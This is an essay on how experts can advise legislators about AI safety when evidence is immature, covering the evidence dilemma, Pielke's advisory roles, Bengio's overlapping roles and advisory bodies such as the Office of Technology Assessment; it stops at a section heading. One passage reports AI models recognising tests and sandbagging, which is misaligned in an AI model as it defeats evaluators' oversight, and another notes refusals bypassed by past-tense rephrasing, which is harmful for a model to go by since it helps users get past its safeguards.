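# Structuring Technical Advice to Legislators When AI Safety Evidence Is Immature

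## Why AI safety evidence is hard to turn into advice

Technical advice to legislators is expert help for members of a law-making body, such as Congress, a parliament or a state legislature, on questions that depend on science or engineering. Few legislators have technical training, and all of them vote on more subjects than anyone could master, so legislatures have long sought expert advice on matters such as acid rain, gene splicing and the ozone layer. They now want it on AI safety, the study of how AI systems can cause serious harm through misuse, malfunction or loss of human control, and of what might prevent it. Most of the concern is about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which a handful of companies build.

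### Where legislators get their expertise

Hearings are the most visible channel for advice. A committee invites witnesses, each gives a short statement (customarily five minutes in the US Congress), and members ask questions. Hearings put claims on the public record, but they are a poor way to weigh evidence. The parties pick the witnesses, and a member who hears two professors disagree cannot tell which one most of the field agrees with. Staff briefings are less visible, but aides do much of the drafting, so an hour with the aide writing a bill may change it more than a morning of testimony.

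When a question needs more than an hour's work, a legislature can commission a report from an outside body such as the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine. That body recruits a committee of experts to carry out an assessment, which is a structured review of existing research to inform a decision. This often takes more than a year. Some legislatures also have a permanent office with its own analysts. Britain's Parliament has the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, and the US Congress had an Office of Technology Assessment from 1972 to 1995.

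Advice that suits a regulator can be nearly useless to a legislator. A regulator applies laws that already exist. An aviation agency certifying an aircraft, for example, has a statute setting out its powers, engineers on staff, the right to demand test data, and a question that stays much the same each time. A legislator must decide whether there should be a law at all, which companies it should cover, who should enforce it, and what the enforcer may ask to see. The chance to decide may come only once in several years, and correcting a mistake takes another majority. So exact measurements matter less to a legislator than a fair picture of what anyone could measure, and how soon. If a regulator lacks access to a company's test results, a legislator can write that access into law.

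### Risk and deep uncertainty

Much of the usual reasoning about public safety assumes ordinary risk, where experts know the possible outcomes and can estimate the probability of each, usually from past cases. Suppose an industrial accident would cost $20 million and, based on long records, has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year. The expected loss is $20,000 a year, so by this reasoning a safeguard that removes the danger is worth buying if it costs less than that per year.

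Now suppose that one group of experts puts the chance at 1 in 100, another puts it at 1 in 100,000, and neither has the records to convince the other. The expected loss is either $200,000 a year or $200. A $5,000 safeguard is worth buying under the first estimate but not the second, and more careful arithmetic won't resolve the disagreement. Analysts use the term "deep uncertainty" for cases where experts cannot agree on how a system works, how likely its outcomes are, or how to value them.

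Advanced AI raises all of these disagreements at once. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, a review with more than 100 expert contributors, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) thought it plausible that AI progress up to 2030 would slow down, continue at its recent rate, or accelerate dramatically if AI systems began to speed up AI research. They could not say whether attackers or defenders would gain more from AI in cybersecurity. They also noted that the level of risk people will accept may differ between regions, a difference no experiment can resolve.

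### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues use the term "evidence dilemma" for a choice legislators face. If they act early, on thin evidence, they may pass ineffective or harmful rules, which can become entrenched. If they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave society exposed to serious damage. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), which the UN General Assembly set up in 2025, uses the same term in its *Preliminary Report* but emphasizes the risk of waiting. It says policymakers need evidence to decide well, but by the time the evidence exists, it might be too late for the decision. This wording leaves the risk of a bad early rule in the background, so an adviser who quotes only one of the two documents slightly tilts the advice.

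Some current rules require extra precautions for models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Developers have since learned to improve models by using more computing power when the model answers a question, which a training threshold does not count. A legislature that had written the threshold into statute would now have the wrong number and a slow procedure for changing it.

The opposite error, acting too late, is easiest to see with open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters (the "weights") for anyone to download. Nobody can recall such a model after release, and users can remove its safeguards more easily than those of a model that stays on a company's servers. A law passed after the release can regulate later models but can do little about the one already released.

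Mistakes from legislating too early also tend to be more visible than mistakes from legislating too late, because people complain about a clumsy rule they must obey, but no one complains about a bill that died in committee until something goes wrong. The panel calls the problem "serious but not insurmountable" and points to tests in realistic working environments and the monitoring of systems after release.

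### What makes the evidence immature

The most obvious difficulty is that AI capabilities change quickly. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems could complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, a year-old measurement would be too low by a factor of three to eight. If the trend held for the two years that a bill might take to pass, systems could by then handle tasks 11 to 64 times as long as those its drafters had read about. Bengio and colleagues reviewed evidence published before December 2025 and reported that AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) could reliably finish some programming jobs of about half an hour. By July 2026, the panel expected agents to manage jobs of days or weeks soon.

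Peer review, in which independent specialists check a paper before a journal accepts it, cannot keep up with AI development. It commonly takes months, and by the end the model under study may have a successor or two. Researchers therefore post papers online as preprints, before any review, and companies publish findings on their own websites. For example, much of the evidence that criminals and state-associated groups use AI for hacking comes from security analyses that AI companies wrote about the use of their own products. These analyses are valuable because the companies can see activity that outsiders mostly cannot, but no independent reviewer has checked the logs behind them. Bengio and colleagues found that tests of AI models often rest on opaque procedures, undisclosed data or unvalidated measures, which are the kinds of problems that review could catch.

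Most of the key data are held by the companies that a law would regulate. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, government experts mainly receive the test results that developers choose to share, and the developers largely design the tests as well. Recent experiments suggest that a developer can keep a model from learning about biological threats by filtering the relevant material out of its training data, but a legislator who wants to know whether a company did so will usually have to ask the company. There are good reasons for some of this secrecy, including trade secrets and security. Universities cannot build their own copies to study, because training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Several governments, including China, the European Union and the United States, have begun to introduce measures such as disclosure rules, incident reporting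 and whistleblower protection, but it is too early to know how much these will reveal.

AI models increasingly distinguish a test from ordinary use, and their behaviour can differ between the two, a problem with no close parallel in older fields of safety testing. Researchers call this capacity evaluation awareness. In experiments, some models have scored lower on a test than they were able to, which researchers call sandbagging. This especially undermines reassuring results, because a model that shows no dangerous ability in a test may lack the ability or may have recognised the test and held back. More tests of the same kind do not separate these explanations. That takes other evidence, such as analysis of the model's internal workings or records of its behaviour after release, and outsiders rarely have either.

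Finally, the most serious harms have not happened yet, so no one can use past cases to estimate how often an AI system will escape human control for good, or a novice will build a biological weapon with a chatbot's help. The evidence consists of laboratory studies, modelling and argument. In 2025 several companies released new models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons. Legislators could easily misread that finding, because "could not rule out" is much weaker than "showed" but much more worrying than "found no evidence". It also remains hard to assess how far practical obstacles, such as obtaining materials, would still stop a novice.

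### What is already well established

Legislators still have a good deal of evidence to work with. No one seriously disputes that AI capabilities have risen. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that the best models' scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of doctoral-level science questions, rose from 36% in 2023 to about 95%.

Several harms are also well documented. People use AI to produce fraud, blackmail material and sexual images of others without their consent, and AI-generated images of child sexual abuse now circulate more often. The panel links chatbots that flatter users and reinforce their beliefs to severe mental health incidents, some of them fatal. Bengio and colleagues class the evidence on AI-generated media and on cybersecurity as robust, but they find that systematic data is missing on how common and how severe the harm from fake content and AI-assisted crime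 is. A legislator drafting a bill on sexual deepfakes therefore has no evidence dilemma about whether the harm is real, but may have one about how large an enforcement budget the problem deserves.

One of the better-supported findings in AI safety is that current safeguards and tests are weak. Researchers have got past models' refusals by rephrasing harmful requests in the past tense. Others retrained language models to sound warmer and found that the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, while their scores on standard tests stayed about the same. An adviser can tell a committee with some confidence that a good test score does not guarantee that a model will behave well in use.

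Other results are sound in the setting where researchers obtained them but can't safely be applied elsewhere. According to research that the panel cites, employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI fell by roughly 15% relative to others. Danish data show almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages. Legislators in the two countries could each cite a respectable study and reach opposite conclusions about young workers.

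Evidence about remedies lags behind evidence about harms. According to UN News's (2026) account of the panel's findings, more than 40 governance frameworks and sets of ethical guidelines exist, but hardly anyone has tested whether they work. A bill needs evidence both that the problem exists and that the proposed rule would reduce it, and strong evidence of the problem does not make up for weak evidence for the rule.

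### Salience, credibility and legitimacy

An adviser may carefully separate solid findings from shaky ones and still have no effect on the law. The best-known explanation comes from environmental policy. In *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (2002), Cash, Clark and colleagues asked why decision-makers so often ignore good research, a question they pursued further in *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They concluded that users must see advice as salient, credible and legitimate. Salient advice is relevant to the decision at hand and arrives in time for it. Credible advice is technically believable, and legitimate advice comes from a fair process that considers the interests at stake. Because users judge all three for themselves, a report can satisfy a federal agency but not the farmers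 it concerns.

The researchers reviewed earlier scholarship, held workshops with practitioners and compared their own case studies of groundwater in the US Great Plains, forecasts of El Niño (the periodic Pacific warming that disrupts weather), international crop research and North Atlantic fisheries. The 2003 study also covered air pollution. According to *Volcano alert level systems*, a paper on how scientists communicate in volcanic crises, the researchers drew on more than 30 case studies.

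In their account, advice worked in southwest Nebraska, where farmers were pumping down the aquifer they depended on. The local water district and the county's agricultural adviser organised a project to build a computer model of the aquifer. Farmers and state officials supplied the questions, such as what would happen if pumping were capped or if farmers switched from corn to wheat. Federal and university scientists built the model under their own peer review, and district technicians measured the wells. By the late 1990s several water districts in Texas also saw a need to limit pumping, but they had no such ties to scientists or state officials, and so had no credible local figures to show the people they would have to regulate.

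The more troublesome finding is that raising one quality often lowers another. Letting decision-makers help set the question makes an assessment more relevant, but it can also make the science look political. A panel that isolates itself to protect its credibility may answer a question that nobody in power was asking. Adding members for the sake of fairness can broaden the subject until it no longer fits the decision. The qualities sometimes rise together, as they did in Nebraska, but the researchers reported no formula for balancing them. They found only that advice tends to fail when any one of the three drops too low. Because they compared cases that mostly involved resource managers and farmers, their findings are more useful as a list of ways advice can fail than as a prediction about a parliament.

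Erica Goldman argues in the Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026) that the US Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, spent most of a decade earning credibility and legitimacy with both parties but never achieved salience. She attributes its closure to too few members using it.

AI safety makes these trade-offs worse. Careful review makes a finding more credible, but when capabilities double within months, the delay also makes the finding less relevant by the time it is published. The engineers who know a frontier model best work for the company that built it. Including them on an advisory panel improves its technical judgment but weakens its claim to fairness, while a panel without them must work largely from what the company has decided to publish.

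## Choosing and declaring the adviser's role

Whether legislators see advice as fair depends partly on what they think the adviser is trying to do. An engineer who explains how a safety test works and an engineer who wants a bill passed might give almost the same testimony, but a committee should weigh the two differently. *The Honest Broker* (2007), by the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr., offers a widely used vocabulary for this difference and draws heavily on disputes over climate policy.

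### Four ways to answer a hungry visitor

In his opening chapter, *Four idealized roles of science in policy and politics*, Pielke imagines a visitor asking a local where to eat. A pure scientist hands over the US government's dietary guidelines and takes no interest in where the visitor eats. A science arbiter acts like a hotel concierge, answering the visitor's factual questions without saying which restaurant is best. An issue advocate steers the visitor to a particular favourite. An honest broker describes all the restaurants in town and leaves the visitor to choose.

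Real people only approximate these types. In a later essay, *An introduction to The Honest Broker Framework*, Pielke doubts that the pure scientist exists, since even research grants come with expectations of usefulness. He thinks most people meet arbiters as expert committees, such as those of the US National Academies. His usual example of an honest broker is a travel website, which shows a customer the possible flights and prices without recommending a destination.

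*Speaking Honestly to Power*, Sheila Jasanoff's (2008) review of Pielke's book for American Scientist, explains that the roles come from combining the answers to two questions. The first is how science serves policy. On the "linear" view, knowledge has to come before action and sometimes dictates what the action should be. On the "stakeholder" view, the people who will use the research should help shape it, and nobody should expect it to be free of values. The second question is how democracy works. On the view Pielke names after James Madison, many interest groups compete, and a scientist who enters politics is one more competitor. On the view he names after the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, experts serve the public by making the available choices clear.

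| | Linear view of science | Stakeholder view of science |
|---|---|---|
| Democracy as competing interests (Madison) | Pure scientist | Issue advocate |
| Democracy as choice among clear alternatives (Schattschneider) | Science arbiter | Honest broker |

An arbiter and a broker can look alike to the committee because, as the grid shows, both want to help someone else decide. The arbiter waits for factual questions, while the broker works out what the alternatives are, which requires learning something about what the decision-makers want.

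### Matching the role to the question

Pielke bases the choice of role on how far the people deciding share the same values and how uncertain the facts are. He gives the example of fifty people in an auditorium. If someone shouts that a tornado is coming, they all want to survive, so better information about the tornado will settle whether they go to the basement. If the same people have to decide whether their community should permit abortion, no amount of research will bring them to agree. Pure scientists and arbiters suit the first kind of case, which Pielke calls tornado politics. According to Dotson's *From Honest Brokers to Thoughtful Partisans?* (2022), when values are in dispute and uncertainty is high, Pielke leaves scientists a choice between advocacy and honest brokering.

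Suppose a committee asks whether training chatbots to refuse requests for weapon instructions reliably stops people from getting them. No member wants chatbots to give out such instructions, and researchers have good evidence that simply rephrasing a request gets past refusals. An arbiter need only answer "not reliably" and describe the experiments.

The committee might then ask whether the law should forbid companies to publish the weights of their most capable models. Members' priorities differ on this question. Some care most about preventing misuse, others about university research that depends on open models, and others about a market that a few firms already dominate. There is also little evidence on how much harm one more release would add. A scientist who says "yes, forbid it" in the same tone as the earlier factual answer, "not reliably," has changed roles without saying so. An honest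 adviser would either argue openly for a ban or set out the alternatives (a ban, a waiting period for outside testing, liability for foreseeable misuse, no new rule) and what researchers know about each.

Much of AI safety falls between these two cases. Nearly everyone wants to keep a novice from building a biological weapon with a model's help, but current tests cannot establish how much help the model gives. The shared aim makes this resemble the tornado case, but the facts needed to settle the decision may not arrive in time. A workable approach is for the adviser to act as an arbiter on the evidence, explaining what it does and does not show, and as a broker on the response, laying out the options for legislators. How much to spend against a danger nobody can measure is a question of values, even among people who fear the same danger.

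Members often move from a technical question ("Do the safeguards work?") to a policy question ("Then shouldn't we ban it?") within a minute. Witnesses can't control that, but they can point out that the second question needs a different sort of answer.

### Stealth advocacy

Pielke warns against a fifth role, the stealth issue advocate, who argues for a policy while posing as a pure scientist or an arbiter. In a 2023 podcast from the University of Colorado Boulder, he said the phrase "just follow the science" embodies this role. In the book's closing chapter, *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, Pielke (2007) calls open advocacy a noble role in any democracy. But he objects to disguising it, because making political arguments in scientific language teaches people to treat scientific findings as political moves.

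Pielke's main example is the reception of *The Skeptical Environmentalist* (2001), in which the Danish statistician Bjørn Lomborg disputed much environmental pessimism. *Scientific American* ran a series of attacks on the book under the heading "Science Defends Itself from The Skeptical Environmentalist". According to *Devaluing Science*, Jonathan Adler's review of Pielke in The New Atlantis, Pielke thought an accurate heading would have described one political perspective defending itself against another, but would have carried much less authority. Adler was no less critical of Lomborg's own claim to be neutral.

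Advisers on any side can disguise a policy preference as a scientific conclusion. An AI researcher who tells legislators that "the science requires" halting a model's release is making an unstated judgment about how much risk is acceptable. So is a company's scientist who says the evidence is too immature to justify regulation, because immature evidence is compatible with acting early as well as with waiting. Pielke makes this point about climate policy, where he thinks most people who cite uncertainty to oppose emission cuts actually object to the cost.

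Adler thinks Pielke blames scientists too much, and the law too little, for stealth advocacy. Under the US Clean Air Act, once the Environmental Protection Agency concludes that a pollutant endangers public health, it has to regulate, even if the required measures suit the problem poorly. Interest groups therefore fight over the finding, because it determines whether the agency must regulate. An AI bill that imposed heavy duties as soon as an agency declared a model "dangerous" would give people the same reason to present a policy preference as a technical opinion. Legislators can reduce stealth advocacy by reserving an explicit decision after the finding for themselves or an accountable official.

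Bruce Smith, in *Can Science Policy Advice Be Disinterested?* (*Issues in Science and Technology*, 2008), thinks Pielke should stop worrying, because politicians assume that everyone has an interest anyway. He recalls asking two staff directors of a congressional science committee, one from each party, whom they would turn to first for scientific advice. Both named their favourite lobbyist, because a lobbyist answers quickly, understands both sides, and would ruin their career by misleading them. This is a single anecdote from 2003, but it supports Pielke more than Smith allows, because everybody knows whom a lobbyist works for, and a lobbyist can earn a reputation for accuracy without claiming to be neutral.

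### Can anyone separate the facts from the options?

Jasanoff mainly objects that Pielke treats the line between factual and value questions as fixed, when research keeps moving it. Climate research turned burning fossil fuels from a lifestyle choice into conduct that many people think society should restrain. In the other direction, new ways of making stem cells might end a moral dispute by removing the need for embryos. A question that Pielke would class as abortion politics this year could become tornado politics later. Jasanoff also argues that values enter while scientists are still collecting and classifying information, long before anyone drafts policy options.

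Even a seemingly factual part of an advisory report, such as a definition, can affect policy. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, argues that the definition of AI in the panel's preliminary report leaves out the people who design and train the systems. The panel may have chosen its wording for other reasons, but if a definition makes harm look like something machines do by themselves, readers will be less likely to think of holding developers liable.

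The philosopher Heather Douglas extends the argument to decisions scientists make in their own research. *Inductive risk and values in science* (Douglas, 2000) starts from the fact that evidence never quite proves a hypothesis, so a scientist must decide when there is enough to accept it. "Inductive risk" is the risk of getting that decision wrong, either by raising a false alarm or by missing a real danger. The two mistakes harm different people, so choosing how much evidence is enough means deciding which mistake is worse.

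Let F be the loss from a false alarm and M the loss from a missed danger. If precautions would prevent the harm entirely, they are worth taking when the probability of danger is greater than F ÷ (F + M). That threshold is 1% if a missed danger is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, and 50% if the two are equally bad. Two scientists who both put the probability at 10% could therefore give a committee opposite advice because they weigh the two errors differently, without disagreeing about any fact.

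Douglas examined studies of dioxin, a toxic industrial by-product, in which researchers had to choose between risking false positives and risking false negatives. They faced this choice when they set the level of statistical significance, and again when pathologists classified borderline growths on slides of rat liver as tumours or not. Different pathologists read the same slides differently. Researchers also faced it when they extrapolated from high experimental doses to the low doses people encounter, because a model with a safe threshold and a model without one can imply very different rules.

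The developers who added safeguards in 2025 because they "could not rule out" that their models would help novices build biological weapons also had to choose which mistake to risk. They judged that a false alarm would do less harm than a missed danger. That judgment may well be right, but it does not measure how dangerous the models were.

Defenders of value-free science reply that scientists should report probabilities and leave the threshold to whoever decides. This is good advice for the last step but helps less with the earlier ones, because somebody has already chosen how many attempts the testers would make and what would count as a dangerous answer before any probability reaches the committee. An arbiter can describe those choices and say which way the result would move if they changed. Pielke concedes part of this, writing that on issues people care about deeply, science arbitration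 "is never far from politics".

### When a fair list misleads

Honest brokering has its own weakness, because somebody must choose which options to list. If a paper offers a legislature three options for frontier models (prohibit them, license their developers, or do nothing), licensing looks like the sensible middle option. If the paper lists voluntary reporting instead of prohibition, licensing looks extreme, even though every option in both versions could be real and accurately described. Giving options equal space can also mislead if one rests on decades of experience in other industries and another on a single essay.

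Pielke says travel-site users don't want airlines to pay for a higher place in the results. But a site that takes no such payments still has to list some flight first.

Jasanoff goes further and argues that experts sometimes serve the public better by narrowing the choice. Her example is Britain's Warnock report of 1984, which proposed allowing research on human embryos, under state regulation, only until the fourteenth day. This limit gave a bitterly divided society a rule it could accept, whereas a wider set of options might have prolonged the dispute. Judging by his later essay, Pielke would reply that narrowing is advocacy, and that advocacy is legitimate if the adviser admits to it. He also accepts that brokers are sometimes unnecessary, for instance when advocacy groups together already cover the range of choices. He thinks brokers matter most where politics is stuck or where the subject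 needs highly specialised expertise. AI safety clearly needs such expertise.

Dotson prefers the "thoughtful partisan", an ideal he takes from the Yale political scientist Charles Lindblom. The thoughtful partisan admits to working for some interests, is honest with the data, and looks for steps that opponents could accept. Lindblom doubted that any analyst had the time, information or detachment to serve "the public interest". Dotson's example is the Massachusetts Toxics Use Reduction Institute, whose scientists help firms find safer, affordable substitutes for toxic chemicals without first proving how dangerous each chemical is. Companies that might have fought regulation became customers for the alternatives. An AI equivalent might work with developers to make safety testing cheaper while legislators argued about whether to require it. Dotson admits that the method tends to produce gradual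 change, which is a serious drawback if Bengio and colleagues are right that AI progress could accelerate dramatically before 2030.

### One person or a committee

Smith compares the honest broker to a unicorn, an adviser with no interests or prior values whom nobody has ever seen in Washington. Pielke largely agrees about individuals. In his essay, he writes that committees do both arbitration and brokering best, ideally as authoritative bodies with good connections to policymakers, because no single person knows everything relevant or sees an issue from every side. In *Pielke on the Fringe* (2025), he describes the name of his newsletter, *The Honest Broker*, as an inside joke because he believes an individual can't do the job.

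A committee can also engage in stealth advocacy. Smith points out that Pielke accuses the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, of doing so, although it has the kind of broad membership Pielke recommends. Broad membership helps with blind spots but does little about a preference that most members share.

Under this scheme, a lone witness can arbitrate on a narrow question within their own expertise, advocate openly, or describe the options they know while admitting that the list is their own. A legislator who wants the full range of options needs to commission an advisory body.

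### Does advocacy cost scientists trust?

Scientists often avoid advocacy because they expect to lose credibility. John Kotcher, a communication researcher at George Mason University, told Eos' *Scientist Credibility Unhurt by Climate Advocacy, Study Suggests* that scientific culture puts a lot of pressure on people to avoid anything resembling advocacy. In the summer of 2014, he and his colleagues tested whether advocacy damages credibility. According to one of the researchers in The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust?*, more than 1,200 American adults read a short biography of an invented climate scientist, Dr Dave Wilson, and one of his Facebook posts. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of six versions of the post, which ranged from plain information to a call for a specific policy.

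According to the publisher's release, *Public may be more accepting of advocacy by climate scientists* (2017), Dr Wilson's credibility fell in only one of the six versions, when he called for more nuclear power plants. Trust in climate scientists as a group did not differ significantly between versions. Dr Wilson's support for limits on carbon dioxide from power plants was also specific and did not reduce his credibility, so the warning against getting too specific that Jacobs reported in *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility* goes beyond the data.

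Each of the six groups had about 200 people, so the study could have missed a small loss of trust. Participants also saw only one post, by a man they had never heard of, while a real adviser builds a public record over years. In a commentary published with the study, the climate scientist Simon Donner welcomed the findings but warned colleagues not to take them as a "green light" to say anything they liked.

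*Controversy matters*, by Beall, Myers and colleagues, extended the design to flu, marijuana, climate change and severe weather. The scientist offered information alone, an uncontroversial solution or a controversial one. Advocacy raised the scientist's credibility in some conditions and lowered it in one. The effect depended a good deal on whether readers thought the scientist was trying to serve the public or to persuade it.

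Floyd Jiuyun Zhang's *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (2023) reports a more discouraging result. The journal *Nature* had endorsed Joe Biden for US president in 2020. Zhang showed some of more than 4,000 American participants a message about the endorsement and the rest an unrelated message about the journal. Reading about the endorsement sharply reduced Donald Trump supporters' trust in *Nature* and also lowered their trust in scientists in general. Fewer of them asked for the journal's articles on vaccines when offered them. Biden supporters hardly changed their opinion of the journal, and Zhang found little sign that the endorsement changed anyone's view of the candidates.

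The studies also tested different things. Kotcher's team tested the effect of one person stating a view on a policy, while Zhang tested the effect of an institution endorsing a candidate, using a real journal and a real election. Together, they suggest that advocacy reduces trust most among people who disagree with it, and that an average across the whole public can hide that loss. The studies didn't test legislators, who often hear from advocates and may react less strongly. But a bill usually needs votes from people who disagree, so a loss of trust within one party matters to an adviser even if average trust holds steady.

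### Yoshua Bengio's several roles

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, is the most prominent test of these roles in AI. He chaired the *International AI Safety Report*, and on 3 March 2026 the UN panel's 40 members elected him co-chair with the journalist Maria Ressa. The UN's *FAQ* calls the panel's work "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", which in Pielke's terms makes it an arbiter that sometimes does a little brokering. When a reporter at the UN briefing that launched the panel's preliminary report asked why it did not recommend an international body to check new models, Bengio said that recommendations would politicise the panel's work and "pollute" its ability to provide evidence.

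Twelve weeks later, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, Bengio called for governments to license frontier AI, require liability insurance and make developers demonstrate safety to independent experts. In the published text he does not mention the panel or say in what capacity he was speaking. On 8 October, in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) urged safety-minded researchers to quit, arguing that safety work inside the companies was not slowing a dangerous race enough. Days later, in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, Nichols (2026) reported Bengio's support for an international regulator, the kind of body the panel had declined to recommend.

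Bengio's views are public and signed, so any reader can allow for them, and none of this is stealth advocacy. Few people have his knowledge, and a rule against experts with opinions would exclude most of the best. He believes the danger is close, and if he is right, keeping quiet to protect a panel's reputation could be the worse choice. A co-chair also cannot simply write his opinions into the report. Ressa told the same briefing that the most contested findings had needed the most evidence and negotiation, so the text was the minimum 40 people could agree on.

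The case against combining the roles begins with the co-chair's own explanation in July that recommendations would politicise the panel. If so, his making them at the Security Council carries some of the same risk. A legislator who opposes licensing can now say that the panel's leader had made up his mind, and careful drafting will not fully answer that objection.

Chairs also have more influence than ordinary members. Tony Oweke notes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that the co-chairs and vice-chairs have to write the panel's rules of procedure, which in comparable bodies cover conflicts of interest. In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) observe that the report's emphasis on frontier AI and catastrophic risk matches the research agendas of some of the panel's most prominent members.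 Without doubting anyone's integrity, they object that the panel did not explain how it ranked its topics, so readers can't tell whether the emphasis came from the evidence or from the panel's membership.

Funding is another issue. Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit that aims to build AI that is safe by design. In the October essay, he told researchers whom he wanted to leave their jobs that LawZero lacked "time, and people like you". *One Expert, Many Seats* (Kahl, 2026) found that the UK's Alignment Project, a research fund, had awarded LawZero up to £697,756 for work that Bengio leads. Bengio had also joined the fund's advisory board. Ministers told the House of Lords that the board has no part in choosing grants, but they did not say what interests its members had declared or whether anyone had stepped aside. Kahl presents this as a gap in the institution's answers and makes no accusation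 against Bengio.

Chairing an assessment while endorsing particular measures on its subject is honest, but on balance it harms the panel. Under a reasonable rule, the chair would refrain from such endorsements until the term ends, while ordinary members could campaign if they said that they spoke for themselves. No one would be barred for having once taken a position, as happened to Sherwood Rowland, the chemist who helped to discover the threat to the ozone layer and was then kept out of assessments of it. Chairs who find the restriction intolerable, as someone with Bengio's view of the danger reasonably might, could resign and speak freely.

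### Saying it aloud

Pielke tells his students that he doesn't mind which role they choose, as long as it isn't stealth advocacy. Legislators will infer a role from an adviser's public comments if the adviser doesn't state one, and they may infer the wrong one. A declaration needs to cover the question, the adviser's interests and past positions, the standard of evidence, and what will happen if a member asks for an opinion. A researcher appearing before a committee might read out something like this:

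> "I study how people get past the safeguards on AI models. You've asked whether those safeguards stop a determined user, and I'll answer that as a question of fact. When I call a safeguard unreliable, I mean it failed more than once in a hundred attempts. You may want a different threshold, and I can tell you how that would change my answer. I haven't come to recommend a vote. If you ask what I'd do, I'll answer as a citizen, and you should know that I signed a letter last year in favour of licensing. A company that this bill would cover pays for part of my research. I can describe the options I know about, but I'll have missed some, so for the full range you should ask a committee."

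## Choosing the body that gives the advice

Legislatures mostly rely on five kinds of adviser, from a single witness to an international panel. In practice, they differ in who may ask them a question and how long they take to answer.

| Adviser | Who commissions it | Who pays | Time | What it delivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single expert witness | A committee, usually through party staff | Often nobody, beyond travel costs | Days or weeks | A written statement and answers to questions |
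| In-house office | Committees, and in some designs any member | The legislature | Days for a briefing, 18 months or more for a full study | Briefings, short notes, long studies with options |
| National academy | A legislature or a government department | Usually the department | Often more than a year | A consensus report, commonly with recommendations |
| Temporary commission | A legislature by statute, or a head of government | Public funds, for the most part | Nine months to several years | Recommendations, sometimes draft bills |
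| International panel | Governments acting together | A host government or an international organisation | About a year per report | A review of the evidence, usually without recommendations |

### Where each adviser falls short

Congress had trouble getting disinterested technical advice long before AI. The Congressional Research Service's 2020 history, *The Office of Technology Assessment*, quotes Senator Edward Bartlett's 1963 complaint that committees weighing a scientific programme took their advice from the people who had thought it up, "the very scientists who will spend the money". AI companies are in a similar position today. In the Federation of American Scientists' *I Want My OTA* (2026), Kate Kohn describes their lobbyists offering draft bills to congressional offices. One draft would let the government block a model only when it posed an imminent, foreseeable risk of more than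 $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. An aide with nobody else to ask cannot easily tell whether that threshold is sensible.

A national academy is much harder to accuse of self-interest. Congress chartered the National Academy of Sciences in 1863 to report on any scientific subject when a government department asked. The government covers the cost of each investigation but pays no fee. Congress now often requires a study by law, and an agency then contracts for it. One drawback is delay. Another is that, for some purposes, the answer comes in the wrong form. Jon Peha, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in 2006 that the Academies generally try to agree on what Congress should do, while many members would rather see the pros and cons of each option and decide for themselves.

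Temporary commissions are closer to politics. Congress set up the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology in a defence law at the end of 2021, and the commission published its main report in April 2025. By July 2026 it was circulating its *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026* (2026), a summary of a bill it had designed. The summary listed the bill as available for introduction in both chambers and gave an address for members who wanted to sponsor it. In Pielke's terms, this is open issue advocacy. It is legitimate, but a legislator should read the commission's account of the problem as part of its case for the remedy. Another drawback of temporary commissions is that the staff who understand the subject leave when the commission ends.

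An international panel spreads the cost of one review across many governments, and no single country's parties control it. But a state senator can't send it a question, and a drafter can't learn from its reports how a liability rule would fit into Texas law.

An in-house office is the only one of the five bodies that a legislator can call directly. Its weakness is that the legislature sets its budget.

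### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972, after a decade of depending on the executive branch for technical advice. Representative Chuck Mosher told the House that members were "constantly outmanned and outgunned" by the agencies' experts. The office's job was to give early warning of the likely benefits and harms of new technology.

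The Office of Technology Assessment was designed above all for party balance. Its governing board had six senators and six representatives, half from each party, and the board's chair alternated between the two chambers with each new Congress. The director was a non-voting member, and a council of outside experts advised the board. Only a committee chair, the board, or the director after consulting the board could start a study. A committee chair could do so on behalf of the committee's senior minority member, but ordinary members could not start one themselves.

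The Office of Technology Assessment started badly despite its evenly split board. By 1977, according to Erica Goldman's history for the Federation of American Scientists, the founding director had resigned, the board's Republican vice chair had quit, and appropriators had cut the budget. A *New York Times* columnist was accusing Senator Edward Kennedy of taking the agency over. Board members also had their own aides working inside the office, which probably made matters worse. The next director, Russell Peterson, a former Republican governor of Delaware, wanted more autonomy. According to an encyclopedia article, *Office of Technology Assessment*, he had the office issue its own list of priorities, from uses of technology in space to the effects of technology on jobs and inflation. Such a list was of little use to a committee chair trying to finish a bill.

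The repairs are usually credited to John Gibbons, who became director in 1979, though the board had to agree to them and stop choosing staff and advisory panels. Gibbons kept the office out of partisan fights, and the panels included experts and interested parties who disagreed with each other. Reports set out options and left the recommendation to members. But Richard Sclove later argued, in a report for the Woodrow Wilson Center, that the office's style hid the value judgments involved in framing any study, much as Jasanoff argues about scientific advice in general.

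### The missile-defence paper

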